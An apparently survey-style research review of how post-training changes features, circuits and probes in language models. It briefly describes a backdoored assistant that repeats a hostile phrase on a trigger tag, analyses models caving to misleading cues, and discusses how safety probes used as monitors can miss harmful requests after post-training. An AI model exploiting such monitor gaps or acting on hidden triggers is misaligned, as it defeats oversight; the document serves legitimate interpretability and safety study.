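The chat-only features mostly concern how the assistant handles a conversation. Some respond to different grounds for refusing a request, and one is active after the model has refused. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, missing information, jokes, requests for a summary or a rewrite, and the length of answer the user wants. About 40% are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A base model may have had little or no training on these markers, so some of the features may be new mainly in that they respond to new markup.

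These features affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 selected BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, measured over nine early tokens of each reply. Adding the other half closed only 6%.

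Even the improved crosscoder misses a lot. In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report that its full reconstruction closed about 60% of the gap over whole replies, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. An SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations did much better. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and the remainder closed 30%. It also found many more chat-specific features.

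Crosscoders miss chat-specific features partly because they have a limited number of features and training favors shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) explain that a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so a feature used by only one model has to be active more often to be learned. In the Claude models they compared, model-exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reduced the problem by reserving some features for content both models share. A later design, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), also reserves features for each model.

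A chat-specific feature is not necessarily new. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations in which two models had the same features but used them on different inputs, and the crosscoder labelled these shared features as exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma. Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. Galichin and colleagues describe this kind of reuse. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish reuse from the creation of a new feature.

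### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Chat models have usually been through several stages of post-training, so these comparisons do not show which stage changed the features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied two stages separately. They trained one copy of a base model with SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions to 47,000 mathematics problems, and another copy with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to the same problems. They did this for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, then trained crosscoders to compare each copy with its base.

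Most features had vectors of similar length in the base and trained models, after both SFT and reinforcement learning. But after SFT, many features were almost exclusive to the trained model, and a noticeable number were almost exclusive to the base model. There were few of either kind after reinforcement learning. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

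This suggests that SFT changes features more than reinforcement learning does, but not that it creates more of them. Shi and colleagues used the L1 loss and measured specificity by vector length, the combination that produced thousands of false chat-only features in Gemma. If SFT only strengthens or weakens existing features, complete shrinkage could make many of them look newly created or lost. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high and trained on another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning runs trained on the model's own. Any of these could widen the tails even if the objective had no effect.

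Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics improved answers to other questions. On questions that only the trained model got right, they found a few features (50 in one model, 16 in the other) that were more active after training across all five test sets. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of its wrong answers. They infer that the base model already had the relevant knowledge. But the base model had failed every question in this test, so changing its answers could not lower its score. On a question with four options, switching from a wrong answer to another option at random succeeds a third of the time, and several of the gains were close to that. The test needs a control that amplifies random features.

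Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for reuse in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, though on a narrow task. They trained a single SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics, so each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint, and the dictionary could include features that appeared only late in training. About ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger were mostly associated with arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. The largest change was more than four times as great at layer 27 as at layer 6.

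When answers had to be in the required format, adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when graders ignored the format. Most of the early gain thus came from better formatting, which features already available to the original model could reproduce. Longer training did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so a result from a short run may not apply to a long one.

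There is also evidence of reuse under SFT. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) finds that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset mainly shifted a small subset of features in a fixed dictionary. This does not necessarily conflict with the heavy tails that Shi and colleagues found, because a fixed dictionary cannot gain new features.

### Distinguishing new features from reused ones

If post-training reuses a direction, some input should already activate it in the base model, and the base model's later layers should respond to it. Latent scaling tests only the first condition, and only on the inputs the researchers supply. For example, a base model might use a feature for declining requests when it continues a transcript of an assistant, but not when it reads ordinary web text. To test the second condition, researchers can add the chat model's direction to the base model and run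 the base model's later layers. The hybrid test by Minder and colleagues used the chat model's later layers, so it does not show whether the base model could already use the feature.

Interventions on training provide more direct evidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that blocking updates to shared features during SFT eliminated the model's reasoning, while blocking updates to base-only features preserved it. This suggests that SFT needed to modify existing features, though it may also have created new ones that depend on them.

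Any count of new features also needs a baseline for how much retraining alone changes the SAE. Researchers often train an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE, and treat differences between the SAEs as changes in the model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* proposes retraining the SAE in the same way on a frozen base model, so that any change in the features must come from retraining. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the base model's SAE fixed, but a fixed SAE cannot represent new features.

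A method should also be tested on models with a known change. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare an ordinary assistant with one that other researchers had trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a particular tag appeared. About 90% of the interpretable exclusive features were related to that behaviour. This shows that a crosscoder can find a known difference, but not that it can distinguish new features from reused ones.

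In a stronger test, researchers would teach one copy of a base model an invented concept and another copy a new use for a concept it already has. They would train each copy with SFT and with reinforcement learning, matching the size of the weight changes as closely as possible. A reliable method should label the invented concept as new and the familiar one as reused. If it did, they could apply it to an ordinary chat model and look for features that no transcript activates in the base model and that don't affect the base model's output when added to it. Such features would be good evidence that post-training had created new features.

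## Do circuits survive post-training, and does the method matter?

Post-training mostly preserves the circuits behind abilities the base model already has, although it can strengthen them and add components. Behaviours that the base model lacks are harder to trace, and in at least one case the mechanism seems to appear only with preference training. It is less clear whether SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning affect existing circuits differently, because few experiments change only the method.

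### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an influential early paper, studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, gave the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, an unrelated task, were right 82% of the time.

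Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned models. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, then divided the resulting accuracy by the full model's. This faithfulness score was 0.97 in a model fine-tuned on conversations, and 0.88 and 0.89 in two fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of 72 heads scored near zero. In the arithmetic models, the circuit alone was right 72–73% of the time, more often than the full base model.

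The heads did the same job in all four models. They passed along the position of the correct box in the prompt, and the last group of heads used that position to attend to the object. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model's circuit into the base model improved the base model's answers, and the researchers traced most of the gain to better information about position.

However, when they searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Circuits of these sizes can have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.41. Comparing lists of heads therefore makes the circuit look heavily changed, even though the original circuit still works.

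Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) reached a similar view in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers, some built to contain a known mechanism. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of them, and an ability that seemed lost came back after a few steps of training on a task that needed it. Neither study compared fine-tuning with preference training or reinforcement learning.

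### A circuit for following hints

*Many Biases, One Circuit* follows one circuit through several stages of post-training. The paper studies cues, which are pieces of text that point to a wrong option without giving evidence for it. Examples include "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. A model "caves" if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly without the cue but switches to the cued option with it.

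To locate the circuit, the researchers used questions on which a cue had changed a model's answer from right to wrong. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the final token with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how often this restored the right answer. They then patched the eight most effective heads together, mostly on new questions. In three models, this reversed 69–92% of the changed answers across four types of cue, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B it reversed only 44%, so the mechanism there is more spread out.

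Some of the heads, called "readers", attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called "writers", have a large effect on the answer but attend mostly elsewhere. This suggests that readers pick up the cue and writers pass it on, but the study tested that path in only one small model, where the writers also passed on the effects of other heads.

The evidence that pretraining built this circuit is fairly good. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a fine-tuned Llama model left its caving rate almost unchanged (0.81–0.82, compared with 0.80). The copying covered only some of the weights, so a more direct test is whether the heads already play the same role in the base model. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, with no training, raised the base model's caving rate from 0.22 to 0.69. Patching three readers and three writers undid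 about half of the switches the dialogue had caused, while patching random heads undid at most 7%.

Prompt format nearly hid this, because in chat format most of the base models rarely answered correctly. They had few correct answers to abandon, so post-training appeared to have created the bias. In plain text, the base models caved often, and post-training significantly lowered caving in four of six models. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues, was enough to raise its chat-format caving to between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.80 after fine-tuning on 939,000 examples.

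Reinforcement learning then made the cues more effective. The study measured susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the cued option. It rose between the DPO checkpoint and the final reinforcement learning checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, by between 0.009 and 0.116. To find out where this change came from, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers. They calculated

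$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}},$$

where *S* is susceptibility, so *M* = 1 means that the swap moved a checkpoint all the way to the other's level. The swap gave values between 0.61 and 0.73 in two families of models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2.

The size of this result is more certain than its specificity to the circuit. In Tulu-3, random sets of layers that included the main writer head changed behaviour as much as the circuit did, so the first controls failed the rule the researchers had set. New random sets that excluded the circuit's layers all gave values below 0.3, but the researchers tested them on the same questions. The circuit also matters much less outside multiple choice. On open questions, patching it reversed 16% of changed answers in one model and 7% in another.

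### The same heads under SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* compares methods more directly, using cases where a model must choose between a supplied text and a memorised fact. Besides the steering experiments described earlier, it includes a search for important heads after training with SFT, DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

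The researchers removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one at a time and listed the eight with the largest effect. They repeated this in the trained models, and every list shared seven or eight heads with the original model's list. The list for a similar task that required recalling a memorised fact shared none. Removing the eight heads also hurt the original task far more than the recall task, so the overlap does not simply reflect heads that matter for every task.

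This is good evidence that SFT and DPO kept the main heads, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because GRPO barely changed the behaviour. On one test, the share of clear answers that followed the text was 55.8% before training, 62.0% after SFT on conflicting texts, 64.6% after DPO and 56.3% to 59.5% across five versions of GRPO. The methods also used different data, and the starting model had already been through post-training. We can't tell from a list of eight heads whether training added weaker ones, as it did in entity tracking. Prakhar Gupta co-wrote both this study and the one on cues, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

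### Refusal circuits under three training methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, report much larger differences between methods. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods. The first was ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, used replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a term to the SFT loss that favours the preferred reply over a rejected one.

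To find the refusal circuits, they patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing. They scaled the effect so that 1 means the patch fully reproduces the behaviour on the other prompt and 0 means it has no effect. Components with positive values support refusal, and those with negative values work against it. They examined individual components only in the five most influential layers of each model.

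| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | One MLP layer dominates (+0.90) | Spread over MLP layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven, mostly MLP layers (−0.44 to +0.25) | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP layers support refusal | One MLP layer works against refusal (−0.36) | Late MLP layers support refusal (up to +0.48) |

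Architecture matters too. After SFT, one attention head dominated the circuit in Llama, while Gemma's circuit was spread evenly across components and Qwen's relied mainly on MLP layers. Some of the component rankings are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components hardly changed after reasoning-augmented SFT (a rank correlation of 0.93). It changed much more after SFT (0.45) and after ORPO (0.39), as one would expect if many components have similar effects.

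The SFT and ORPO models had different training data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the comparison as holding the data fixed. They trained the SFT model on 16,000 harmless instructions from a general dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so they trained that model on 11,179 BeaverTails prompts and no general instructions. A difference between the SFT and ORPO circuits could therefore come from the missing general instructions.

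SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT have the same loss but imitate different replies. Yet in all three models, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was more similar between SFT and ORPO than between either of them and reasoning-augmented SFT, so the content of the replies seems to have mattered more than the objective. The reasoning may also affect the measurement, since the Gemma and Qwen models wrote it out before answering and the researchers removed it before classifying the answer.

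The study traced refusal circuits only in the post-trained models. It therefore shows that different post-training recipes can lead to different circuits, but not how much of any base model's circuit survived.

### Does reinforcement learning preserve more than SFT?

Earlier work had found that models forget fewer of their old abilities under reinforcement learning than under SFT. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) suspected that this is because reinforcement learning preserves more of the circuits, and they tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the model to answer science questions and tested it on other abilities, including common sense, factual accuracy and programming.

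To find each circuit, they took pairs of chemistry questions with different answers and trained a mask to select the heads whose activations, when copied from one question to the other, changed the answer to match. A penalty limited the number of heads selected. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT circuit had about 265 and included 52% of the original circuit's heads, while the reinforcement learning circuit had about 296 and included 68%. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, the SFT circuit included 59.0% of the original circuit's heads and the reinforcement learning circuit included 72.5%.

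These percentages need a chance baseline. The model has 576 heads, and the original "circuit" includes just over half of them. A random set the size of the SFT circuit (265 heads) would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and one the size of the reinforcement learning circuit (296 heads) would include 51%. The SFT figure of 52% is therefore only about 6 percentage points above chance, and the reinforcement learning figure is about 17 points above. About 5 points of the 16-point gap would be expected from the difference in circuit size. Repeated searches in the original model would show how much of the remaining gap is ordinary variation between searches.

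The order of training also matters, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the SFT model rather than to a separate copy of the original. Their result suggests that reinforcement learning after SFT moved the circuit back towards its original form, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone would have disturbed the circuit less. The circuits came from chemistry questions, so they do not show whether the mechanisms for common sense or programming survived.

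Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast in mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same mathematics dataset with SFT and with GRPO, and searched for circuits every 100 steps. SFT steadily added heads that were not in the original circuit, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added fewer, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. In a related model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, about two-thirds of the original heads were still active.

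Some of the new heads may appear because Park and colleagues searched the two models with different inputs. For the original model, they used its own style of answer as the normal input and a reasoning model's answer as the corrupted one. For the reasoning model, they did the reverse. A head that responds to phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem" could therefore look new even if the original model would have used it on the same text.

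The ablations are inconclusive. Removing the new heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered its score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten of the heads that SFT had added to Qwen2.5-Math often brought scores close to zero, but this does not show that those heads are specific to reasoning, because removing heads from an unrelated trivia circuit in the smaller reasoning model had the same effect.

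### A mechanism that appears with preference training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the clearest example of a behaviour that depends on the training method. The researchers added a direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A model that always answers "yes" would appear to detect every injection, so the useful measure is how much more often the model reports an injected thought when there is one than when there isn't. On this measure, neither the base version of OLMo-3.1-32B nor its SFT checkpoint could distinguish the two cases. The ability first appeared at the DPO checkpoint.

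The researchers then fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies:

| Training | Reports with an injection minus reports without (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | −15.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
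| DPO with the preference labels shuffled | +0.6 |

This is a better test of the objective than most because SFT and DPO used the same preferred replies. DPO also used the rejected replies, but so did the shuffled version, which scored near zero, meaning the model still could not tell the two situations apart. The model had to learn to favour one reply over the other. Leaving out safety, mathematics, code or any other category still gave a positive score, so no particular subject matter was necessary. DPO also worked when applied directly to the base model (+8.4), so SFT was not a necessary first step.

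The researchers found the circuit in another model, Gemma3-27B. "Gate" features in the later layers usually promote the answer "no". An injected concept activates many weak features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". When the researchers restored the top gate features to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the main gate feature responded much more weakly to injections, and no single MLP layer stood out as one did in the chat model.

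A researcher who studied only the base model or the SFT checkpoint would therefore have missed the mechanism. But post-training may not have built all of it. Gemma's base model reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Its answers didn't depend on the injection, but it may still have carried a signal of it. Post-training could then have added the default "no" and connected the existing signal to it. A probe for injections in the base model's later layers would help to show whether that signal was already there. It is also uncertain whether DPO alone produces Gemma's circuit, because the researchers' own DPO training of the Gemma base model reached only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the released chat model.

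### Behaviour, method or measure?

The type of behaviour explains much of the disagreement. Circuits held up best for entity tracking, following cues and relying on a supplied text, all of which the starting model could already do. They changed more for refusal, long chains of reasoning and detecting injections, which post-training teaches or greatly extends. But this pattern partly reflects how researchers find circuits. They need a model that performs the task, so they have no circuit to compare against if the base model never performs it. The study of cues also shows that changing the prompt format can make an old mechanism look new.

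Differences in measurement probably matter just as much. Studies that test whether the old heads still work, or compare only the strongest few, tend to find that the circuit is preserved. Studies that compare whole circuits find more change, since the overlap depends on how much of the model counts as the circuit. Both results can be true, because an old circuit can still work well and yet be an incomplete guide to the new model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) warns against using a circuit located before training to decide which components to train, because the circuit changes during training.

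The evidence that the training method matters is narrower. The injection experiments show that training a model to contrast two replies can produce a behaviour that training it to imitate the better reply does not. The refusal experiments vary the method and the data together, so they cannot isolate the effect of the method. The comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning suggest a difference but don't establish its size. None of these results shows that one method reliably destroys circuits that another preserves.

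To separate these explanations, researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same two behaviours, one that the base model already performs moderately well and one that it lacks. The SFT copies would imitate the preferred reply to each prompt, the DPO copies would learn from the same reply paired with a rejected one, and the reinforcement learning copies would train on the same prompts with a reward fitted to those pairs. Each method would need several runs, and the comparison should use checkpoints that perform equally well, because a method that has barely changed a behaviour will preserve its circuit.

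The researchers would then search for circuits several times in each model, using the same text in a format the base model can handle. For the existing behaviour, they would run each trained model with only the base model's circuit active, then with that circuit removed. If the circuit were still sufficient and necessary after SFT but not after DPO, the training method would be responsible for the difference. For the new behaviour, they could copy activations from the trained model into the base model one layer at a time. If the base model's remaining layers then produced the behaviour, training would have given an old mechanism a new input. If no layer worked, training would probably have built some of the later steps as well.

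## Does a probe trained on a base model still work after post-training?

A probe trained on a base model usually still ranks inputs well after post-training. The best evidence comes from probes for harmful requests and for whether statements are true. But the probe may still fail as a monitor, because post-training can shift its scores so that the old threshold misses cases or raises false alarms. Post-training can also change whether the model uses the property that the probe reads.

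### Harmful requests in four model families

The most direct test is *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger R1 model. Successors inherit their base model's coordinates, so the probes didn't need a learned map between the models' activations.

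The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, with alarming words in both groups. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is unsafe. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt missing from its training data. The study also measured each model's safety direction and the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's. A model's safety direction runs from its mean activation on safe prompts to its mean activation on unsafe ones.

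| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: base probe / own probe | Rotation | Instruction-tuned: base probe / own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

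The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

These figures do not rule out a small loss. In one family, the confidence interval includes a drop of 0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the training sets overlap. The successors were also slightly easier to probe than their base models, which hides part of the loss from reusing a probe. On XSTest, a probe trained on the successor itself scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred one. Tsatsos also gave the chat models plain text, without the conversation markup they normally receive. Minder and colleagues found many chat-specific features on those markup tokens, so a test in chat format could give a different result.

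### Why a rotation need not hurt

A probe's score is $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $b$ is a constant. If post-training moves an activation at right angles to $w$, the score doesn't change.

Suppose that in the base model the harmful prompts lie 2 units from the harmless ones, in the direction of $w$. Post-training then pushes the two groups a further 1.4 units apart, at right angles to $w$. This turns the line between the groups by about 35°, since the tangent of 35° is about 1.4/2 = 0.7. The separation along $w$ is still 2 units, so the old probe works as well as before. A new probe could do better by also using the added separation. This would produce the pattern in the table, where the old probe still works but the successor's own probe does slightly better.

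A rotation does some harm if the groups keep the same distance and only the line between them turns. Let $d'$ be the distance between the two groups' means, divided by the spread within each group. If both groups form round normal clouds of equal size, the best probe's AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe's AUC is

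$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For the distilled Llama model, a new probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce $d'$ to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886, so the old probe would lose less than 0.05 relative to the new one. The old probe's measured AUC was 0.897, slightly higher than this estimate.

Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the successor's separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's output. This explanation is tentative because it rests on four values and the instruction-tuned models did not show the same pattern.

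Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUC, so an auditor should test the old probe on labelled examples run through the successor model rather than rely on the angle.

### Alarming words and harmful requests

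A probe that detects alarming words would transfer well too, because post-training probably doesn't remove a model's representation of them. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text of the prompts alone. On XSTest, the best version had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On OR-Bench, it reached 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, so the probe's advantage in one model family was only 0.03.

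At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, so the representation that survives post-training is partly one of how dangerous a request sounds.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

An old threshold can fail while the AUC stays the same. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests and catches 75% of the harmful ones. The AUC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.98.

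If a successor lowers every score by 0.5, the two groups are still 3 units apart, so the AUC stays at 0.98, but the old threshold catches only 57% of harmful requests. If every score rises by 0.5 instead, the threshold catches 88% of them but flags 3.4% of harmless requests, more than three times as many as before.

Tsatsos found a change like the second case. At a fixed threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. The AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042.

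An auditor can easily correct a uniform shift by running harmless requests through the successor and setting the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the first example, the new threshold would be 1.83, and detection would return to 75% without any new harmful examples. But the harmless sample has to resemble the requests that the model will receive. A threshold that Tsatsos chose to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts in the same base models.

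### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

Truthfulness probes also transfer well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT version and the released instruct model. Their probe was the direction from the mean activation on false statements to the mean on true ones, computed on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On the tuned models, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the tuned model's own probe.

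Du and colleagues also found that the base model's direction switched the tuned models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the tuned models' own directions did. This is evidence that the shared direction affects behaviour. It is less clear that the direction represents truth, because they read it at the end of a prompt that asks for one of those two words, where the activation may already contain the answer the model is about to give.

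For refusal, Du and colleagues tested steering rather than probe transfer. They built a direction in each model from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the base direction made the instruct model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for its own. The SFT model was an exception, since the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

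These results are compatible with Tsatsos's finding that harmful-request probes transfer, because a model can keep representing harmfulness along much the same direction while another direction controls whether it refuses. The low similarity between the refusal directions may also arise because Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the most effective direction, and the best location may differ between models.

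They studied confidence by examining entropy neurons, again without probes. These neurons make a model's output distribution flatter or sharper without changing the order of the candidate tokens. The base and tuned models largely had the same entropy neurons, so these neurons do not explain why the models differ in confidence.

A model can also retain information that it no longer expresses. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that probes trained on base models could sometimes predict answers that the tuned models normally refuse to give, though less well for political figures and invented names.

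### What a model represents and what it answers

The main complication is that post-training can change a model's readout while a probe keeps working. Laubrock (2026) studied this in *Represented but misread*, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were human-written chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, along with AI-written counterparts of each.

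Laubrock measured both the answers and the probes by the separation $d'$ introduced above, scoring each answer as the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". A $d'$ of 0 means guessing, and a negative value means the model leans towards "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A misplaced threshold cannot cause a negative value, because it would shift every text's score equally.

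The probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chat messages and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well. The models' own answers often had a $d'$ near or below zero. Post-training lowered it further, by 0.34 on average, with drops in 14 of 18 comparisons.

To find out what had changed, Laubrock first trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. Probes that read the tokens of the text lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many had the maximum score, which would hide a small loss, but the largest loss on the harder chat messages was still only 0.16. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers.

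The probe's position therefore matters a lot. This may be one reason the harmful-request probes transferred so well, since Tsatsos probed the end of the request itself, with no question after it. Du and colleagues probed the final token after a question, but at a layer chosen for its strong truth signal, and Laubrock found that the loss grew with depth.

Laubrock then used two kinds of causal test. One, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. If post-training had changed only the last steps of the computation, each hybrid would perform like the version that supplied its upper layers. This did not happen in Apertus, an open model with 32 layers. On the textbook summaries, the base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59, while the reverse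 hybrid scored −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the change, but both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so stitching also has effects of its own.

Activation patching copied internal states from one version into the other at chosen tokens. At layer 16, replacing the base Apertus model's states for the text with those of the SFT version left its $d'$ at 0.43, while replacing its states for the question after the text lowered it to −0.42. By the middle of the network, the difference between the versions therefore lay in how the model drew information from the text. In lower layers, the text states carried part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2, the other model tested this way.

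### A perfect probe and a wrong answer

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In all six base models, probes at the last token separated true from false statements perfectly. Yet the base version of Apertus answered "False" almost every time and had a $d'$ of −0.88. SFT raised its $d'$ to 4.54, the maximum in this test. In OLMo 2, $d'$ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

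In the base version of Apertus, a probe detects information that the model does not use in its answers. The model's later layers may have been unaffected by the direction the probe found, or may have responded to a different one.

The result also depends on the probe's training examples. Laubrock trained probes on simple affirmative statements and applied them to negated ones in the same model. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43). They seem to have detected whether the city and country in a statement belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, probes trained in the same way tended to score the true statements higher (0.69 and 3.05). The same training method therefore seems to have produced probes that detected different things before and after post-training.

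SFT changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement as well as the readout, even though probes at the last token had perfect scores both before and after. When Laubrock copied the SFT version's states for the statement into the base version at layer 12, this alone transferred 82% of the improvement. In the other three models tested, the highest figures were between 19% and 45%.

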